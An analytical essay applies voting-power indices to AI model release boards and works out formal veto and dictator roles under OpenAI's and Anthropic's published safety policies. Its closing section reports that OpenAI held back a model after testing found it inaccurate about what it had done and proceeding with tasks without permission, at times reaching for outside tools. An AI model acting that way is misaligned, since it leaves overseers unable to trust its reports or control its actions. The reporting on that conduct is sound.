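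In 1989, in a case about New York City's Board of Estimate, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Banzhaf index as a test of equal representation. The Court considered the calculation too theoretical because it ignored how the board worked from day to day. Four years later, the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York relied on that ruling when it declared Nassau County's weighted voting unconstitutional, and called the system "completely incomprehensible to most citizens". In 1996, a legislature with one member for each of 19 districts replaced the county's board.

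### When reviewers do not vote like coins

The Banzhaf measure assumes that members vote independently of each other and that each is as likely to vote yes as no. The Hempstead bloc violates the first assumption, and a release board probably violates both.

Even odds are probably unrealistic, because a board that votes on nearly finished products is likely to approve more often than it refuses. Suppose each reviewer on the four-seat board approves 90 per cent of the time, still independently, and the quota is 7. Product's vote then matters only when safety and legal approve and security refuses, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.081. The same calculation for the other reviewers gives these probabilities of being decisive.

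| Reviewer | Even odds | 90 per cent approval |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.625 | 0.981 |
| Security | 0.375 | 0.171 |
| Legal | 0.125 | 0.081 |
| Product | 0.125 | 0.081 |

Safety's vote becomes decisive almost every time, because the others nearly always provide the 3 votes that safety needs. Security loses more than half of its power, since its vote is decisive only when safety approves and legal or product refuses. With the same weights and quota, safety is less than twice as powerful as security at even odds of approval and almost six times as powerful at 90 per cent.

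A reviewer's power depends on whether the votes are independent, even if each reviewer is equally likely to approve or reject a model overall. Suppose half of the models that reach the board look safe, and each reviewer approves those 90 per cent of the time, while the other half look dangerous, and each reviewer approves those 10 per cent of the time. Each reviewer still approves half of all models, but safety's probability of being decisive is now 0.545, security's is 0.135, and legal's and product's are 0.045 each. Compared with independent voting, the three lighter reviewers have lost 64 per cent of their power and safety only 13 per cent, purely because the votes tend to go the same way. Reviewers who all read the same test results would produce this pattern, and a stricter one if they differed only in how much risk they accept.

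*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the coin-toss model on real elections. If votes were independent coin tosses, percentage margins would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, so a state with a hundred times as many voters would have a tenth of the margin. The relationship the paper found in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 implies that such a state would have nearly half the margin. The number of voters had a similarly weak effect on margins in elections to American legislatures and in European national elections.

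Their explanation is that whole regions and countries swing together, for example after a recession or a scandal. To check it, they removed the national swings from the presidential data and shuffled congressional districts at random into artificial states. The square-root pattern then appeared almost exactly. This evidence comes from electorates of thousands or millions, and a board of four has no comparable vote margins to measure. But the explanation also applies to the board, because a worrying test result can move all four reviewers at once.

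### What the indices are meant to describe

In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) objected that power indices either ignore what members want or include it in ways that give unstable results. They also argued that no index can take account of the strategic side of procedure, especially the power to set the agenda. This second objection has some force for companies, because an executive who chooses which version of a model comes to the vote, and when, has influence that no count of swings includes.

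In a follow-up paper, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) criticised the habit of treating all possible states of the world as equally likely, since the answer depends on how one divides up the states. The two main indices illustrate this, because each is based on a different assumption that seems a neutral way to express ignorance. If all eight combinations of the other three reviewers' votes are equally likely, safety is decisive with probability 0.625, its Banzhaf measure. If instead each number of yes votes among those three, from zero to three, is equally likely, the probability is 0.583, which is safety's Shapley–Shubik index of 14/24.

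Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, replied that the indices ignore preferences on purpose. An index describes the decision rule as an "empty shell", before anyone in particular fills the seats. They argued that designers of a constitution should not fit it to the current members' preferences, because governments and alliances change. Members' actual power also depends on their preferences and relationships, and the power that comes from the rule is the benchmark for comparison. On procedure, they pointed out that one can combine simple voting games to represent several bodies acting in turn.

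They also examined a rival measure from the same debate, which places each voter's preferred outcome in a geometric space and measures how close the actual decision comes to it. When they assumed a perfectly symmetric space and drew all the positions independently at random, the rival measure equalled the Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant. They took this as further support for Banzhaf's count as the right measure when only the rule is known.

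Gelman and colleagues accept that a rule should not depend on passing political circumstances. They note that nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes because it is far from the national median. But they think an assumption made in advance should still be right on average, and the coin-toss assumption was wrong on average in every electoral system they examined. In their view, treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. On the board with safe-looking and dangerous-looking models, for example, all four reviewers have the same approval rates, yet some combinations of votes are much more common than others.

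The case for ignoring members' preferences when measuring voting power is stronger for the European Union than for a release board. A country's preferences may change if the next election brings in a new government, but whoever holds the job of head of product is responsible for getting products out. If that responsibility makes every holder of the seat inclined to vote yes, a company designing its board has good reason to include that tendency when calculating voting power.

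A dummy is never decisive, and a veto player could have stopped every release that passed, whatever the approval rates and however correlated the votes. Only the measured power of the reviewers in between depends on how the others vote. To measure it, a company could replace the coin toss with approval rates from its own past decisions.

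## Who can release a model, and who can stop one, under the labs' written rules?

Anyone can work out from a company's published policy who is a veto player, a dictator or a dummy, without knowing how its reviewers tend to vote. These roles describe *formal* power, which follows from the written rule. *De facto* power also depends on how people behave and what information they receive.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish policies that name the people who approve risky models. Neither describes its rule as a voting game, and in several places the wording fits more than one, so a reviewer who has a veto under one reading can be a dummy under another.

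### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. Before a release, staff send their test results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. If the model has reached a dangerous level of capability, the group also assesses the safeguards. The group can ask for more evidence, or it can recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards.

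"OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or a person whom the chief executive designates, makes "all final decisions", including the "go/no-go" on each release. It can also decide without the advisory group, which has no ability to "filibuster". The voting rule is therefore [1; 1, 0], where leadership has the weight of 1, so leadership is a dictator and the advisory group is a dummy. Any *advisory reviewer*, meaning a person or body whom a company consults without needing their consent, is also a dummy. The group would still be a dummy in the formal sense even if leadership followed its advice every time.

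The group has its own dictator, the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The other members therefore cannot outvote the chair, even on what to recommend. Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms.

The group settles a few questions itself. It approves the threat models, descriptions of how a model could lead to severe harm, and in ambiguous cases it decides whether the framework applies to a model. These decisions affect which models get a full review and what leadership learns about them, but they do not let the group stop a release that leadership wants.

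OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in one of the dangerous areas until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This condition can block a release only if somebody has the authority to find that the model fails it. That authority belongs to leadership, which decides after the advisory group gives its assessment and can accept "any residual risks". The condition therefore gives leadership a reason to refuse a release, but it does not add another player with a veto.

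The framework does not limit whom the chief executive may designate. The head of product could make the final decision on one release and the head of safety on the next, and the formal analysis would be the same for both.

### Could OpenAI's board force a release?

The same appendix puts the board of directors above leadership. "Where necessary", the board may "reverse a decision" or "mandate a revised course of action". If the board can use this power only to stop a release that leadership has approved, and not to order one that leadership has refused, the rule is [2; 1, 1] and each has a veto.

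Taken literally, the board's power to reverse leadership's "go/no-go" decision covers refusals as well as approvals. Because the board acts last and can reverse either answer, it would always get the outcome it wants. That would make the board the dictator, and leadership a dummy whenever the board had a view of its own.

The wording favours the literal reading, that OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive's refusals to release a model as well as approvals. A board that could overrule only approvals would also be unusual. But the power appears in a paragraph about oversight, and OpenAI's later commitments about its safety committee mention only stricter safeguards and halted releases. The difference would matter if a cautious chief executive held back a model that the directors wanted to release.

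Under both readings, leadership's decision stands unless OpenAI's board reverses it, so the board's silence counts as consent. So far only an explicit yes has counted in favour of a release, but for this board a director who does nothing must also count as a yes, even one who never hears about the release.

### The committee that can halt a release

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. The original nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, subject to conditions. Several of these concerned the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board.

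Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), this committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among the commitments Delaware secured. If the full board stays out of the decision, the rule is now [2; 1, 1], with one vote for leadership and one for the committee. Leadership is no longer a dictator but keeps a veto, because the committee can halt a release but not order one.

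California's agreement describes the committee's power in two ways, which differ in what happens if the committee does nothing. Under one paragraph, a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation will give the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, so a release that needs approval can't go ahead until the committee approves it. Another paragraph gives the committee authority to halt releases, which means a release goes ahead unless the committee stops it.

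The approval right is supposed to be consistent with "current practice" before the reorganisation, which OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) had described. Company leaders would brief the committee on major releases, and the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". This sounds more like a right to object than a right to approve. It is also weaker than a veto unless the committee decides when its concerns have been addressed. The power to halt in the 2025 agreements has no such end point and belongs to the committee alone.

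The contract would probably settle the question, but by September 2026 OpenAI had published neither it nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the reorganisation, called for the release of both and quoted court testimony by Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, that requests for more data "prior to final review" had ended up delaying models. If releases wait for a final review, the committee's silence has not counted as consent in practice.

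The number of committee members needed to stop a model also depends on whether the committee votes to approve a release or to halt one. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person panel. Its voting rule is not public, but if it acts by a majority of its members, approving a release takes three votes, so two members can block it. Halting a release also takes three votes, so under that rule the model is released if the members split two against two.

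Since then, the OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is joining the committee. If nobody has left, it has five members. A majority is still three, and it now takes three members to stop a release, whether the committee votes on approving it or on halting it. The table shows the Banzhaf measures when a release needs both leadership and the committee.

| Committee | Members needed to stop a release | Leadership's measure | Each member's measure |
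|---|---|---|---|
| Four members voting on approval | 2 | 5/16 | 3/16 |
| Four members voting on a halt | 3 | 11/16 | 3/16 |
| Five members, either kind of vote | 3 | 8/16 | 3/16 |

Each member's measure is the same in all three cases, even though stopping a release is harder in some than in others. Leadership's measure more than doubles when a committee of four votes on whether to halt a release instead of whether to approve it, because the committee is then much less likely to block the release.

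The approval right covers only actions "relating to safety and security", and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained how it interprets this phrase. In an interview carried by Fortune, Kolter described the committee's concerns broadly, as "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and not only threats to humanity's existence. The article's examples include a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. Under a narrow interpretation, some releases would not need the committee's approval and could go ahead unless it used its power to halt them.

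### When OpenAI's board and its committee disagree

The Preparedness Framework was written before the reorganisation and refers to a single board. OpenAI now has two, one for the nonprofit and one for the corporation. Whether anybody can overrule the committee depends partly on which board inherited the power to reverse decisions.

Suppose the corporation's board inherited the power to "reverse a decision". The board could overrule leadership but not the committee, because the contract requires the corporation to respect the committee's approval right. If "reverse a decision" is read literally, a release would need the consent of both the committee and the corporation's board, and leadership's view would matter only if the board took no position.

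If the nonprofit's board inherited the power, the committee is part of the body that might want to overrule it. California's agreement has no rule for this case. The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but overruling the committee on a single model may not count as such a change. A full board that could overrule the committee and reverse leadership's refusals would be a dictator over everyone else.

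The two boards would probably act as a bloc, as Hempstead's two supervisors did in Nassau County, because they share so many members. According to Not For Private Gain, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board in September 2026. Christiano is another exception, because he attends the corporation's board only as a non-voting observer.

The agreement with California also allows the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, not the financial interests of stockholders. A weighted voting game cannot represent this restriction on how directors choose their votes, because the game specifies only which combinations of votes are enough to pass a decision.

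OpenAI's later documents add no new approver. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix for details of how the company governs deployment. It rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but does not specify who decides what is acceptable. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary exercises "systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes, but has no stated power to approve or block a release. In announcing the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

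OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, promised that the company would revise its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the framework's highest level, and that the company judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The announcement uses "we" throughout and does not identify who made that judgement. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no revised framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, so the April 2025 version was probably still in force.

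### Anthropic's two signatures

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Most of its approval rules concern the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. Internal experts draft the report and collect feedback. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the policy, for "final review and approval". GovAI lists the appointment of such an officer among the commitments in the policy's first version.

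The chief executive and the officer "make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment or development plans. Afterwards they share the decision with Anthropic's board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose approval Anthropic needs in special cases. The rule is [2; 1, 1, 0, 0], with the weights listed in the order chief executive, officer, board and Trust. The chief executive and the officer each have a veto, and the board and the Trust are dummies.

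Unlike OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's policy does not explicitly give the board the power to reverse the decision. The board is a dummy in this procedure, but a company's board normally has general authority over its executives, and a safety policy does not remove that authority.

The policy contains no rule for a disagreement between the two executives. The phrase "the CEO and RSO" suggests that both must agree, in which case a disagreement means no approval. But the officer is an employee, and the chief executive might claim the right to decide alone. The rule would then be [1; 1, 0, 0, 0] in practice, with the chief executive as dictator and the officer as a dummy. However, the officer's listed duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so an officer could rule that the policy requires two signatures. The policy does not specify who appoints the officer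 or who can remove one.

If both signatures are necessary, either executive can block the release of a new model by refusing to sign. Risk Reports also cover every model that Anthropic has already made public. If the two executives could not agree on a report about those models, the models would stay available and Anthropic would miss a publication deadline. Refusing to sign therefore gives an executive strong power over new models but little over existing ones. The safety seat's veto on the four-seat board was similarly weak when the vote was about withdrawing a model.

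Many releases happen between two reports. If a release was part of the plans that the chief executive and the officer approved with the last report, it already has both signatures. For other releases, the clearest requirement is the officer's duty of "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", but the policy does not define "relevant". Anthropic must also publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, but the policy names no approver for it. The officer seems to have a veto over releases outside the approved plans, but the policy does not specify who else must agree.

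### When Anthropic's board and the Trust get a vote

Sometimes a company accepts that AI systems like its own are dangerous but argues that it adds little to the danger, because other developers' systems pose similar risks anyway. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If such an argument "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report needs the "explicit approval" of the board and the Trust as well as the two executives. The rule becomes [4; 1, 1, 1, 1], so each of the four has a veto. Because the approval must be explicit, a board that does not respond has not approved the report.

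Under the ordinary rule, the chief executive and the officer each have a Banzhaf measure of 1/2, while the board and the Trust have 0. Under the marginal-risk rule, all four have 1/8. Either executive can still stop any approval alone, but each one's power to initiate an approval falls from 1/3 to 1/15. The share of vote patterns that lead to approval falls from 4 in 16 to 1 in 16. The board and the Trust each count as one voter in this calculation, although both are groups and the policy does not set out how either reaches a decision.

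The policy does not assign anyone to decide whether marginal risk plays a "major role". This looks like a question of interpretation, which would make it the officer's decision. The officer, one of the two people whose decision the extra votes are supposed to check, might therefore decide whether those votes take place.

OpenAI has a provision for similar circumstances. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first assess that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The decision goes through the usual process with no added votes, so the advisory group remains a dummy.

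Anthropic uses a very different quota for deciding whether the public version of a Risk Report leaves out too much. A report counts as "significantly redacted" if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that it is. This is a quota of one, [1; 1, 1, 1, 1], so each of the four is a passer, whose yes is enough, and nobody has a veto. By the formula for blocking quotas, 4 − 1 + 1 = 4, all four must agree to keep the label off a report, so the chief executive cannot do so if any of the others objects.

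The label obliges Anthropic to arrange a full external review only if the report also covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The policy does not name the people who reach that conclusion, and they can prevent this kind of mandatory review by not reaching it. But the Trust can also request an external review, public or private, whatever the model's capabilities, so it is a passer on this question too.

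The reviewers have no vote. They receive a nearly complete version of the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving theirs. In an ordinary case, the two executives have already approved the report by then. Anthropic asks for the reviewers' comments within 30 days, and the reviewers publish their comments on the report's reasoning, conclusions and redactions. Anthropic aims to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust review a report, and may require this later. That would give the reviewers a chance to influence the four approvers in a marginal-risk case, but they would still be dummies in the formal sense.

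The Trust has more control over who the reviewers are. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to select them but only has to consult the board, so the Trust has a veto over the selection and the board is a dummy.

### Who can change the rules?

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive, the officer and the board could remove the Long-Term Benefit Trust's veto in marginal-risk cases without the Trust's consent, which makes the veto less secure. The two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". The rule for changing the policy is therefore [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], in which the Trust is a dummy.

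Anthropic rewrote its policy completely in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The 29 April revision gave the Trust the power to approve external reviewers and the right to request a review. Anthropic could remove both powers through the same procedure, although it would have to publish the new version and record the differences.

OpenAI's leadership can change the Preparedness Framework in much the same way. The advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, but under the standard process leadership decides unless the board intervenes. The group therefore cannot give itself a veto, and leadership could remove one if the group had it.

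The Safety and Security Committee's authority is more secure because it comes from a resolution of the nonprofit's board, the contract with the corporation and the agreement with California, which OpenAI can end only with the attorney general's written consent. The committee could still halt a release even if OpenAI rewrote the whole Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's policy contains no comparable protection for the powers it gives the Trust.

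### The formal positions

Each dictator also appears in the veto-player column. For OpenAI, "board" means whichever board can reverse decisions, and "committee" means the Safety and Security Committee.

| Decision and reading | Veto players | Dictator | Dummies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI release under the framework alone; board stays out | Leadership | Leadership | Advisory group |
| OpenAI release since October 2025; board stays out | Leadership, committee | None | Advisory group |
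| The same, if the board can reverse approvals only | Leadership, committee, board | None | Advisory group |
| The same, if the board can also reverse refusals by leadership but not a halt by the committee | Committee, board | None | Leadership, advisory group |
| The same, if the board can overrule everyone | Board | Board | Leadership, committee, advisory group |
| Anthropic Risk Report, if both executives must agree | Chief executive, officer | None | Board, Trust, external reviewers |
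| The same, if the chief executive prevails in a disagreement | Chief executive | Chief executive | Officer, board, Trust, external reviewers |
| Anthropic Risk Report that relies on marginal risk | Chief executive, officer, board, Trust | None | External reviewers |
| Labelling an Anthropic report "significantly redacted" | None | None | None of the four |
| Changing Anthropic's policy | Chief executive, officer, board | None | Trust |

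## When does one safety reviewer decide alone?

A reviewer with a veto can stop a release alone, and a dictator can also approve one alone. On the four-seat board, safety has 4 votes, security 3, legal 2 and product 1. At a quota of 7, safety has a veto but isn't a dictator. The board can vote in 16 ways, and the outcome matches safety's vote in 13 of them. In the other three, safety votes yes but the release fails because security and at least one of legal and product vote no.

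Those three patterns are the only ones in which the outcome can differ from the safety reviewer's vote. If something about the people on the board keeps the patterns from ever occurring, the safety reviewer decides every release, even though nobody has changed the voting rule. The safety reviewer is then a *de facto* dictator, meaning that the outcome follows the reviewer's own judgement in every case that comes up. The judgement has to be the reviewer's own because a colleague who always copied the safety reviewer would also be on the winning side every time.

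### When colleagues defer

Suppose security always votes as safety does, perhaps because the safety team runs the tests and security has no time to check them. If safety votes yes, the release gets at least 7 votes, which is enough to approve it. If safety votes no, the release can get only the 3 votes of legal and product, so it fails. Safety therefore decides alone. Legal and product are dummies, and security still casts 3 votes, but its own opinion of the model no longer affects the outcome.

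The safety reviewer becomes a dictator only because the security reviewer copies their approvals, which removes the board's second check. If the security reviewer copied only the refusals and otherwise judged independently, every outcome would be the same as under fully independent judgement, because the safety reviewer already has a veto.

It also matters whom security copies.

| Security copies | Veto players | Dictator | Reviewers whose own judgement never matters |
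|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Safety | None | None |
| Safety | Safety | Safety | Security, legal, product |
| Legal | Safety, legal | None | Security, product |
| Product | Safety, product | None | Security, legal |

In the last row, product can block any release, though it has only one vote of its own. If safety copies security, rather than security copying safety, security becomes the dictator, and the two still have 7 votes between them. Someone who saw only the votes could not tell which one was copying the other.

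Hoede and Bakker (1982), in *A Theory of Decisional Power*, built a model that can. Each member starts with an inclination, yes or no. Influence turns the inclinations into votes, and the voting rule turns the votes into a decision. A member's power depends on how often the decision agrees with that member's original inclination, whatever the member's vote was. Hoede and Bakker assumed that reversing everybody's inclination always reverses the decision. That fails on the four-seat board, where safety alone cannot release a model and neither can the other three without safety. Rusinowska and de Swart (2006) removed the assumption. In their version, with n members,

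*power* = (cases of agreement − cases of disagreement) / 2ⁿ

When no reviewer defers to another, safety's power is (13 − 3) / 16, or 0.625, the same as its Banzhaf measure. When security copies safety's vote, safety's power rises to 1. Security's vote then matches the decision in all 16 cases, but its own inclination matches in only 8, so its power is 0.

In practice, one reviewer rarely defers to another every time. If security copies safety four times out of five and otherwise votes on its own judgement, safety's judgement is decisive with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.625, or 0.925. The probability for legal and product falls from 0.125 each to 0.025 each. A board can therefore be close to a dictatorship even when its records show occasional disagreements between security and safety.

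### Orders and permission

Copying is voluntary, at least formally. Inside a company, a reviewer may also need a manager's permission to approve something, or may have to follow the manager's orders. These two constraints have different effects.

Gilles, Owen and van den Brink (1992) modelled permission in *Games with Permission Structures*. Each player may have superiors, and can contribute to a coalition only if all of those superiors belong to it too. To find out whether a coalition wins, one first strikes out every member who lacks a superior's permission and then applies the ordinary rule to whoever is left. (In a variant that Gilles and Owen developed, permission from one superior is enough.)

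Suppose security reports to safety and needs its permission. At a quota of 7, this changes nothing, because no coalition could win without safety anyway. At a quota of 6, security, legal and product could previously release a model over safety's objection. Now security's 3 votes don't count without safety's permission, and legal and product have only 3 between them, so safety gains a veto.

Permission can only take votes away from a coalition, so it never makes a losing coalition win. It cannot turn safety into a dictator at a quota of 6 or 7, because safety still lacks the votes to release a model alone. The exception is a board where safety already has enough votes. Under [4; 4, 3, 2, 1], for example, safety is a passer without a veto. If security needs safety's permission, legal and product are one vote short when safety refuses, so safety becomes a dictator. A chief executive who has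 no seat on the board, but whose permission every reviewer needs, has a veto. The chief executive still cannot release a model the reviewers reject without the power to order them to vote yes.

Hu and Shapley (2003) model orders and permission together in *On Authority Distributions in Organizations*. Every member of the organisation has a "command game", a simple game that specifies which groups can make that member act and whose consent the member needs. The Shapley–Shubik index of each command game measures how much control each colleague has over that member. Authority is then divided into shares so that each person's share equals the sum, over all members, of the member's own share multiplied by the person's index in that member's command game. The mathematics is the same as for the long-run behaviour of a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states.

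A chief executive who can act with the agreement of either the safety officer or the head of product has the command game [3; 2, 1, 1], with indices of 2/3 for the chief executive and 1/6 for each of the others. If the other two take orders from the chief executive, the shares that balance are 3/4 for the chief executive and 1/8 for each of the others.

If the safety officer becomes fully independent and takes orders from nobody, the balancing shares become 1 for the officer and 0 for everybody else. The officer has a little control over the chief executive and nobody has any over the officer, so more authority flows to the officer with each round and none flows back. Yet the officer can't stop anything, because the chief executive needs only one colleague's agreement and can order the head of product to give it. Hu and Shapley meant their measure to describe long-run influence across an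 organisation, and this example is a good reason not to use it to determine who decides a particular release.

### When everyone judges the same risk

A reviewer can also become a de facto dictator even when no one defers to anyone else. Suppose all four reviewers read the same estimate of the risk that a model will cause serious harm, and each approves if the estimate is no higher than their own limit. The limits are 1 per cent for safety, 2 per cent for security, 4 per cent for legal and 8 per cent for product.

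| Estimated risk | Who says yes | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 per cent | All four | 10 |
| Above 1, up to 2 per cent | Security, legal, product | 6 |
| Above 2, up to 4 per cent | Legal, product | 3 |
| Above 4, up to 8 per cent | Product | 1 |
| Above 8 per cent | Nobody | 0 |

Only five of the 16 voting patterns can occur. At a quota of 7, a release needs all four reviewers, so the board releases exactly the models that safety would release alone. At a quota of 6, it releases exactly the models that security would release alone. Safety has 40 per cent of the votes at that quota and the largest Banzhaf share, 5/12, but the board would release the same models whether safety accepted a risk of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent or zero.

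The deciding reviewer on any such board is the one whose votes bring the total to the quota when we add votes in order from the most permissive reviewer to the strictest. Everyone more permissive approves whatever that reviewer approves, and together they have enough votes. If that reviewer says no, so does everyone stricter, and the remaining votes fall short. On this board, product decides at a quota of 1, legal at 2 and 3, security from 4 to 6, and safety from 7 to 10. Raising the quota from 7 to 10 gives three more reviewers a veto but changes no decision. Under unanimity, the strictest reviewer decides whatever the weights.

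This is a weighted version of the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. With an odd number of equal members and a simple majority, the count stops at the middle member.

The Shapley–Shubik index has a concrete meaning when reviewers can be ordered from most to least permissive. Suppose we know their weights but not their order, and consider every order equally likely. A reviewer's index is then the probability that they are the deciding one, because it is the share of orders in which adding their weight brings the total up to the quota. At a quota of 7, the safety reviewer's probability is 14/24. Once we know the order, an index that averages over orders is not much use, because one reviewer has all the power and the others have none.

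For sign-off rules without weights, the minimal winning coalitions also determine the board's limit. A coalition approves a model only if its strictest member does, so each coalition has the limit of its strictest member. The board's limit is the most permissive of these coalition limits. At a quota of 7, the two minimal winning coalitions are safety with security, and safety with legal and product. Both have a limit of 1 per cent, so the board does too.

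The same method shows that the safety reviewer can alone set the whole board's limit anywhere up to 4 per cent, but no higher. If safety raised its limit to 3 per cent, the board would follow. At 5 per cent, the board would stop at 4 per cent, because legal would then be the strictest member of the more permissive coalition.

### When the reviewers judge different risks

The result depends on all reviewers ranking models in the same order from least to most risky, which reviewers with different jobs may not do. Safety might ask whether a model could help someone make a weapon, security whether someone could steal it, and legal whether it exposes the company to lawsuits. Everyone but security would approve a harmless model that is easy to steal, and their 7 votes would exactly meet a quota of 7. If legal also objected, only safety and product would vote yes, and the release would fail with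 5 votes despite safety's approval, which is one of the three patterns that keep safety from being a dictator.

A company could check its records for this. If security once approved a model that safety refused, and another time refused one that safety approved, the two reviewers can't both have been applying fixed limits to the same estimate.

Small disagreements about the size of a single risk matter less. Suppose each reviewer privately estimates the risk to within a factor of 1.4 of its true value. Safety then approves only models with a true risk of at most 1.4 per cent, and security refuses only models with a true risk of at least about 1.43 per cent, so security still never refuses a model that safety approves. Larger errors can break this order, first between reviewers whose limits are close together.

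A reviewer's limit may also depend on what the model is good for. The head of product might accept 8 per cent for a flagship model and almost nothing for a minor update. If such changes alter the order of the reviewers' limits, a different person decides. I expect most real boards to share one body of test results but also have a few concerns that are each specific to one reviewer.

### Control over the other seats

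An executive who can hire and fire reviewers may not need a vote. Suppose a chief executive with no seat on the board can replace any reviewer overnight, at no cost. The chief executive can then replace a reviewer who refuses a release with someone who will approve it, so a reviewer who foresees this might as well approve. The chief executive only has to control enough seats to reach the quota, and at a quota of 7, the safety and security seats are enough. Controlling those two seats also lets the chief executive block any release, since the other two reviewers together have only 3 votes.

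At a quota of 7, a chief executive who controls every seat except safety's can stop a release but can't force one through. A company that wants an independent check therefore has to protect only the safety seat from dismissal. This would not work at a quota of 6, because the other three reviewers can outvote safety.

In practice, dismissing a reviewer takes time and attracts attention. A refusal holds if the executive would rather give up the release than accept the delay and publicity. Fixed terms make dismissal harder, though less so as the term nears its end. Anthropic's policy leaves open whether the chief executive can remove the Responsible Scaling Officer. If so, a successor could provide a missing signature.

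The power to appoint has a less obvious effect when reviewers differ only in how much risk they accept. On the board with limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 per cent and a quota of 6, security decides, and hiring an even stricter safety reviewer changes nothing. Hiring one who accepts 5 per cent raises the board's limit from 2 to 4 per cent, because safety and legal can then release a model without security. An executive in a hurry would therefore most like to fill the safety seat, even though the current safety reviewer's limit has no effect.

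A committee's chair can also have special powers, which vary a lot. If a committee has four members with one vote each, including a chair who breaks ties, the rule is equivalent to [5; 3, 2, 2, 2]. The chair's Banzhaf measure is 3/4 and everyone else's is 1/4. Without a tie-breaker, a release would need three votes and each member's measure would be 3/8. The chair's advantage is large, but the other three can still outvote the chair unless the chair has the final say, as in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

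Reporting lines are harder to judge. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's denial. In the denial, OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement were "all reporting to Saachi Jain", its head of safety. If those three leaders adjusted their assessments to Jain's views, they would in effect give one opinion. The article offers no evidence that they do, and the reporting line gives Jain no vote on releases.

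### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Six weeks later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, and Jain was the public face of the decision. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help, but it was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users and staying within its permissions. It wasn't always truthful about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, at times trying to use external tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

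Jain explained these results in an interview with Zeff and said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers and the decision to OpenAI, without naming anyone who made it. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while Beaumont wrote that it was delaying it. Jackson (2026) wrote in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

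Jain explained the decision but may not have made it, since the written rules allow several possibilities. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had the formal power to refuse. Altman could also have designated Jain to decide, or routinely followed Jain's advice, which would make Jain a de facto dictator in Hoede and Bakker's sense. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board could also have halted the release. In each case the public would have seen poor test results, a refusal and an explanation from the head of safety.

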